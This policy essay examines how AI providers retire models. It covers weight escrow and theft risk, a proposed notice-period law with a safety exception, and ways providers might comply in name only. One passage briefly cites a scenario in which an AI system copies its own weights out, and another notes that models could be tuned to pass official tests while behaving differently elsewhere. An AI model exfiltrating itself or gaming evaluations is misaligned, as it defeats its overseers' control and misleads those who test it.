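Escrow and archives avoid publishing the weights, but each gives thieves another target. Suppose that each organisation holding a copy has the same chance *p* of having it stolen in any year, and that thefts are independent. With *n* holders over *t* years, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). If *p* is 1%, the chance over ten years is about 10% with one holder and 26% with three. Nobody knows the real value of *p*, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the risk can grow.

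An encrypted copy of the weights in an offline vault should be much safer than the copies on the many connected servers that run a model in service, so it adds little to the danger while the model is in use. The provider could also give the encrypted copy to one organisation and the key to another, so that a thief would have to steal from both. But fully verifying the deposit requires decrypting the weights and running them, which removes part of this protection. For a model that could cause serious harm, it would be sensible to verify the deposit once, on the provider's premises, and then seal it.

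Keeping even one copy of a model's weights may sometimes be too dangerous. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Haggstrom imagines Anthropic discovering, after release, that a model is extremely good at something like designing biological weapons. The company might then need to destroy the weights to keep people from stealing them or an AI system from copying them out. Haggstrom concludes that Anthropic should not have promised to keep every model. One reader replied that researchers could study such a model in a maximum-security facility with no network connection and delete it by a fixed date.

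Haggstrom's scenario is a good reason for an exception to a preservation duty, but not for rejecting the duty, since few models are likely to be that dangerous. An escrow contract would need the same exception, with a way to make the escrow agent delete its copy quickly.

### Escrow does little when a healthy company retires a model

An escrow agreement that released the weights only if the provider became insolvent would not have helped users of GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, because OpenAI and Google were both solvent when they withdrew those models.

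| Problem | Arrangement that fits best | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A small AI supplier or companion app fails | Escrow | Someone has to run and pay for the system |
| A researcher wants to check an old result | Closed archive | Ordinary users get no access |
| A model turns out to matter years after its retirement | Private preservation | The provider decides whether to bring it back |
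| A healthy provider retires a model that people still want | Publication, for models safe enough to release | Many users can't run it, and nobody can recall it |

Ordinary escrow contracts often list the end of support as an event that triggers release, so a law could in principle make retirement one too. The escrow agent would then pass the weights to another company, which would run the model with proper safeguards and pay the original provider a royalty. Users would get GPT-4o itself without OpenAI having to serve it or publish the weights.

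Requiring OpenAI to transfer a model to a new host would still be a continued-access duty, but another company would carry it out. The new host would need the same chips, and OpenAI would have to give its trade secrets to a potential competitor. The host would also need enough customers, and Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that few are usually left by the time a model shuts down. GPT-4o might have attracted a host, but most retired models probably wouldn't.

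## What would a notice rule add to contracts and competition?

Requiring notice would burden a provider much less than requiring escrow or continued access. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already give some notice voluntarily, so a law would be useful only if it fixed a problem that contracts and competition don't.

### The case for leaving it to the market

Large customers can negotiate the terms they need. OpenAI sells some developers dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, and it let business and education customers keep GPT-4o in custom GPTs for seven weeks after other ChatGPT users lost it. Customers who can't negotiate can still leave, so a provider that keeps breaking people's software should lose them to one that gives better warning. Protest can also work. In August 2025, OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, though no law required it to.

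A rule would also have drawbacks. Anthropic retires models to make room for new ones, so longer notice could delay a release when chips are scarce. Legal advice on complying would take a bigger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's. Short notice may also suit many customers, such as programmers, who tend to leave a top model within months anyway.

### Where the market falls short

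Most people accept a provider's standard terms. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined the public terms of five providers and one company that hosts other firms' models. None guaranteed that a particular model would stay stable or that the company would announce changes. Privately negotiated contracts may be better, but they protect only customers with bargaining power. Wu makes the same point about individuals and small organisations.

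Providers can compete on notice only if customers can trust their promises and will leave a provider that breaks them. In autumn 2024 Anthropic promised six months' notice and a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year after a model's launch. It now promises 60 days and lists its earliest dates under the heading "Tentative retirement date". Mistral, a French provider, promises six months' notice for generally available models but gave only three before retiring Mistral Large 2411 on 31 May 2026. OpenAI is doing the same with GPT-4.1. Facchini could compare promise and practice only in these two cases, so they don't show how often providers give less notice than they promised.

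Few developers switch providers after a model is retired, and Kim found that those who reported a breakage were no more likely to switch than those who didn't.

The market-failure argument for a notice rule is that competition may produce less notice than customers would pay for. Customers choose a model before they know when the provider will retire it, and switching may be expensive by the time the provider announces a date. Short notice saves the provider money and leaves customers with most of the cost.

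The argument isn't conclusive, since some customers may stay simply because they don't mind. But those customers lose little if a provider has to keep a promise it chose to publish, and careful customers gain a date they can plan around. The evidence therefore supports binding promises more clearly than any particular minimum period. But if the law relied on promises alone, providers could respond by promising less.

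Protest is an unreliable substitute for a notice rule. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, but in its announcement it discussed only GPT-4o's users in any detail. Even those users failed the second time they campaigned. In October 2026, eight months after the removal, 量子位 reported that users had flooded a Reddit question session with Sam Altman to ask for the model back.

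A longer notice period need not add running costs, because a provider that plans ahead can announce a retirement earlier and still switch the model off on the same day. If the provider doesn't plan ahead, moving from 60 to 180 days' notice means running the model for another 120 days. That would cost about $272,000 for the four H100 servers priced earlier at $826,944 a year. This amount would be negligible for OpenAI but 14% of revenue for a company with revenue of $2 million, so small providers that run their own models need a shorter period.

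| Users | Protection without a law | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|
| Large businesses | Negotiated dates, dedicated capacity | A standard period that they can change by contract |
| Small developers | Published policies that the provider can cut | Binding promises, and a minimum so that providers can't promise almost nothing |
| Chat and companion users | Protest, and some general consumer rights | A minimum that they can't sign away |
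| Researchers | Occasional special access | A minimum, though it won't let anyone repeat the experiment later |

### What the rule would contain

The duty to give notice should fall first on the company that controls the weights, because it decides when to retire the model. The duty should apply whenever users can no longer get the same model in the same product, including when the model is removed from a chat menu.

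A notice rule could require resellers to forward a provider's retirement notice to their customers within five working days. At present, Anthropic emails affected customers of its own API but tells people who use Claude through a cloud platform to check the dates themselves. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells models, normally gives 14 days' notice, though it may adjust this to fit the schedules of providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies that host open-weight models could have lighter duties, since customers can often find the same model elsewhere.

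**When notice starts.** The notice period should begin only once the provider has contacted affected users and any replacement it recommends is available to them. The replacement also has to last, so a rule could require it to have at least a year of promised service left. In August 2026, OpenAI was advising users of GPT Image 1.5 to move to GPT Image 2 before 1 December. On 10 November, it announced that GPT Image 2 would shut down on 10 February 2027. Users who moved at the December deadline would have had 71 days before the next shutdown.

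No study identifies the right length for a notice period. A reasonable draft would require 60 days for chat products and 180 for generally available API models, or 60 if the provider is small. Sixty days gives chat users time to finish projects and say goodbye, and a failed California bill on games used the same period. OpenAI already promises developers six months, so 180 days should be workable for a large provider.

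**Each model would carry an earliest retirement date from release**, much as connected devices in the UK carry a support date, and chat users would see it in the model menu. A provider could still offer a short-lived model if it stated a fixed end date at launch. The earliest retirement date also needs renewing. Anthropic did not expect to retire Claude Haiku 4.5 before 15 October 2026. That date has passed and the model is still active, so developers can now count on only 60 days' notice. The rule could require the stated date always to be at least one notice period away.

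Kim recommends **warnings inside API responses** because emails can go to the wrong person. OpenAI already publishes a `shutdown_date` for models, but a developer's software has to request it. specification.website's *Deprecation and Sunset*, a guide to web standards, describes two headers (extra lines of data sent with a response) that give the dates when a service becomes deprecated and is due to end. Adding them would take a provider very little work. They help only if the developer's software records or displays them, and someone still has to act on them. In 94% of the migrations Kim examined, developers had to edit the program itself, not just a settings file.

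**Export and refunds.** Chat users should be able to download their conversations, custom instructions and saved memories in a format that other programs can read. Subscribers who cancel because of a retirement should get a refund for the unused part of their subscription. Customers who recently paid for fine-tuning need a refund too. OpenAI's schedule appears to let some existing customers start fine-tuning GPT-4o until 6 January 2027, eight days before the company shuts down the resulting models.

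A notice rule should keep both the old model and its replacement available throughout the notice period and leave customers free to compare them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that six of nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. It proposes legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest. A notice rule could extend that protection to customers testing a replacement.

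### How published proposals compare

American chatbot bills offer little that a notice rule could copy. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Common Chatbot Provisions*, sort the requirements in state and federal bills into six groups, including transparency, age checks and data protection, but none of the groups is about model retirement.

*KTP-Deprecation*, a technical proposal for retiring AI agents and models, sets a minimum of 180 days in which nobody can create new agents on the old model, followed by at least 90 days of security fixes only. This nine-month minimum is too long for most hosted models, but closing the model to new users first, as with grandfathered telephone services, is a good idea.

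Facchini suggests that a deprecation notice could trigger a fresh audit. New York City requires employers to have hiring software audited for bias, and an audit can serve as evidence for up to a year. None of the providers Facchini studied promises a year's notice, so a provider can retire a model while its audit still counts. A new audit takes time, which is another reason to give business users longer notice than chat users.

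*The Deprecation Grief Protocol* (2026) draws on public testimonies from February 2025 to April 2026 to argue that AI companies leave users to bear the emotional harm of sudden retirements. It proposes a six-point ethical protocol for AI laboratories. The testimonies come from people who chose to describe a loss, so they can't show how common the harm is. The protocol also leaves enforcement to the companies whose behaviour prompted it.

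One pattern it identifies is "anticipatory loss", distress that begins before the model has gone. Notice itself causes this distress, which is a reason not to give companion users the longest possible warning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues offer a partial answer. One of their designs is a cloud-shaped companion whose limited lifespan the user knows about from the start. They also found that people who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. A firm date and an easy way to leave earlier would give users some of that control without requiring the law to prescribe a farewell.

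Wu wants providers to hear from users before making major changes. A formal comment period would slow decisions, and organised campaigns might dominate it. A less burdensome rule would require the provider to publish its reasons, describe how the replacement differs and answer the main objections. That would partly provide the explanation that users most often demanded in #keep4o posts.

### A safety exception

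OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice when "safety or compliance concerns" require it, and OpenAI alone decides when they do. A legal exception could be more precise:

1. A provider may withdraw or restrict a model immediately if it has good reason to believe that the model poses a serious risk during the notice period, and that filters, limits on who can use it or a return to an earlier version would not reduce the risk enough.
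2. On the same day, it must tell users what it has withdrawn, the general reason, whether the model may return, and how to export their data and get a refund. It may withhold details that would help an attacker.
3. Within three working days, it must send the regulator its evidence, including incident reports or test results, a comparison with the replacement, and the safeguards it considered.
4. Within 30 days, the regulator must accept the withdrawal, order the provider to restore the model for the rest of the notice period, or impose a penalty.
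5. A provider may also withdraw a model to obey a court or regulator.

The provider can shut the model down before the regulator reviews the decision, because waiting for permission during an attack would be reckless. The later review discourages abuse as long as the penalty exceeds what the provider saves by shutting down early. The regulator should also ask whether the provider still sells the same model elsewhere. OpenAI kept GPT-4o snapshots in the API for months after removing the model from ChatGPT, so if it had claimed an emergency, it would have had to explain why the danger was limited to ChatGPT.

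The exception could also discourage providers from retiring dangerous models quickly. A provider being sued over a model may avoid calling it dangerous and leave it running for the full notice period. American federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs prove fault by pointing to safety measures taken after the harm. A statute could treat a provider's use of the exception the same way, while still letting plaintiffs use the underlying test results.

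### Complying in name only

A provider could meet the letter of a notice rule while still taking the model away early.

| Tactic | Countermeasure | Cost of the countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a model a preview indefinitely | The label expires after six months, or when the model becomes a product's default | Providers may release fewer experimental models |
| Changing a model silently | A dated public log of changes, checked by outside tests | Some entries could help attackers, and testing costs money |
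| Rerouting requests to a newer model | Treat it as a retirement, name the model that answered, and let customers choose an error instead | Software set to return an error will stop working |
| Raising the old model's price steeply | Freeze the price during the notice period | The provider absorbs any rise in chip prices |
| Tightening usage limits | Let existing customers keep their recent level of use | The provider has to reserve capacity |
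| Withdrawing from the country | Apply notice, export and refund duties to the withdrawal | Some providers may never enter a small market |

Models can keep a preview label for a long time. OpenAI served one snapshot of GPT-4o Realtime Preview, dated 17 December 2024, until 7 May 2026. It gave users nearly eight months' notice, but its current policy for previews would have allowed two weeks.

Silent changes are the hardest to police. The Chinese provider DeepSeek used the name `deepseek-chat` for ten documented releases in 19 months. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven providers with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot was using. They propose three triggers for disclosure. A large change in a model's abilities or refusals would require a new safety evaluation, a measurable drift in its answers would require updated documentation, and a change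 to the system prompt, a filter or another part would require a log entry. Somebody would have to decide how much drift matters, and providers could tune a model to pass the official tests while its behaviour changed elsewhere. To make that harder, Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or keeping some private.

Even a fixed snapshot's behavior may change over time. Facchini gave GPT-4.1 the same startup pitch in September 2025 and September 2026, varying only the founder's name and university. The model offered founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than others the first time and about €13,000 more the second. The cause is unknown, but OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that these changes can affect a model's output. A useful log would need to include those changes as well as new versions.

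Freezing the old model's price doesn't protect users from a price increase on its replacement. Google now sends requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose price will double by late January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026). A retirement notice should therefore disclose any planned increase in the replacement's price.

No law can make a provider stay in a country. But a notice duty costs little compared with revenue from the EU or California, so a provider is unlikely to leave either market because of one. A small country has less bargaining power and would do better to copy a larger market's rule than to write a stricter one.

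### Three withdrawals under the draft rule

OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT on 29 January 2026 and removed the model 15 days later. Under a 60-day notice rule, the earliest removal date would have been 30 March, 45 days later than the actual date and four days before business customers lost the model in custom GPTs. Users would also have received a personal message and an explanation of how the newer models differed.

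OpenAI could probably have given ChatGPT users more notice without running the model any longer. On 18 November 2025 it told developers that `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the API version of ChatGPT's GPT-4o, would shut down on 17 February. That gave developers 91 days' notice, while people who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT got 15. OpenAI may not have settled its plans for ChatGPT by November, but a legal deadline would have given it a reason to decide sooner.

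On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would shut down Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, giving customers 60 days' notice that included the Christmas holidays. The replacement, Opus 5.5, rejects requests that change the default "temperature", a setting that controls how varied the answers are, so some customers need to change more than the model's name. A 180-day notice rule would require Anthropic to keep Opus 4.5 available until 22 May. If Anthropic had announced the retirement when it released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, it could have shut down the old model on 21 March under the same rule, only 58 days later than planned. The extra time would mainly help customers who test carefully.

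Emergencies need different treatment. Facchini records that Anthropic's Fable models were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026, starting three days after Fable 5's release. Fable 5 returned with unchanged weights and a new safety filter, which suggests that safety was the reason for the interruption. Under the draft exception, Anthropic could have withdrawn Fable 5 at once, told users that day and sent its evidence to the regulator by 17 June. Few people could have come to depend on the model in three days, so the harm to users would have been small. The regulator would mainly have asked whether Anthropic could have kept the model running for some customers while it built the filter.
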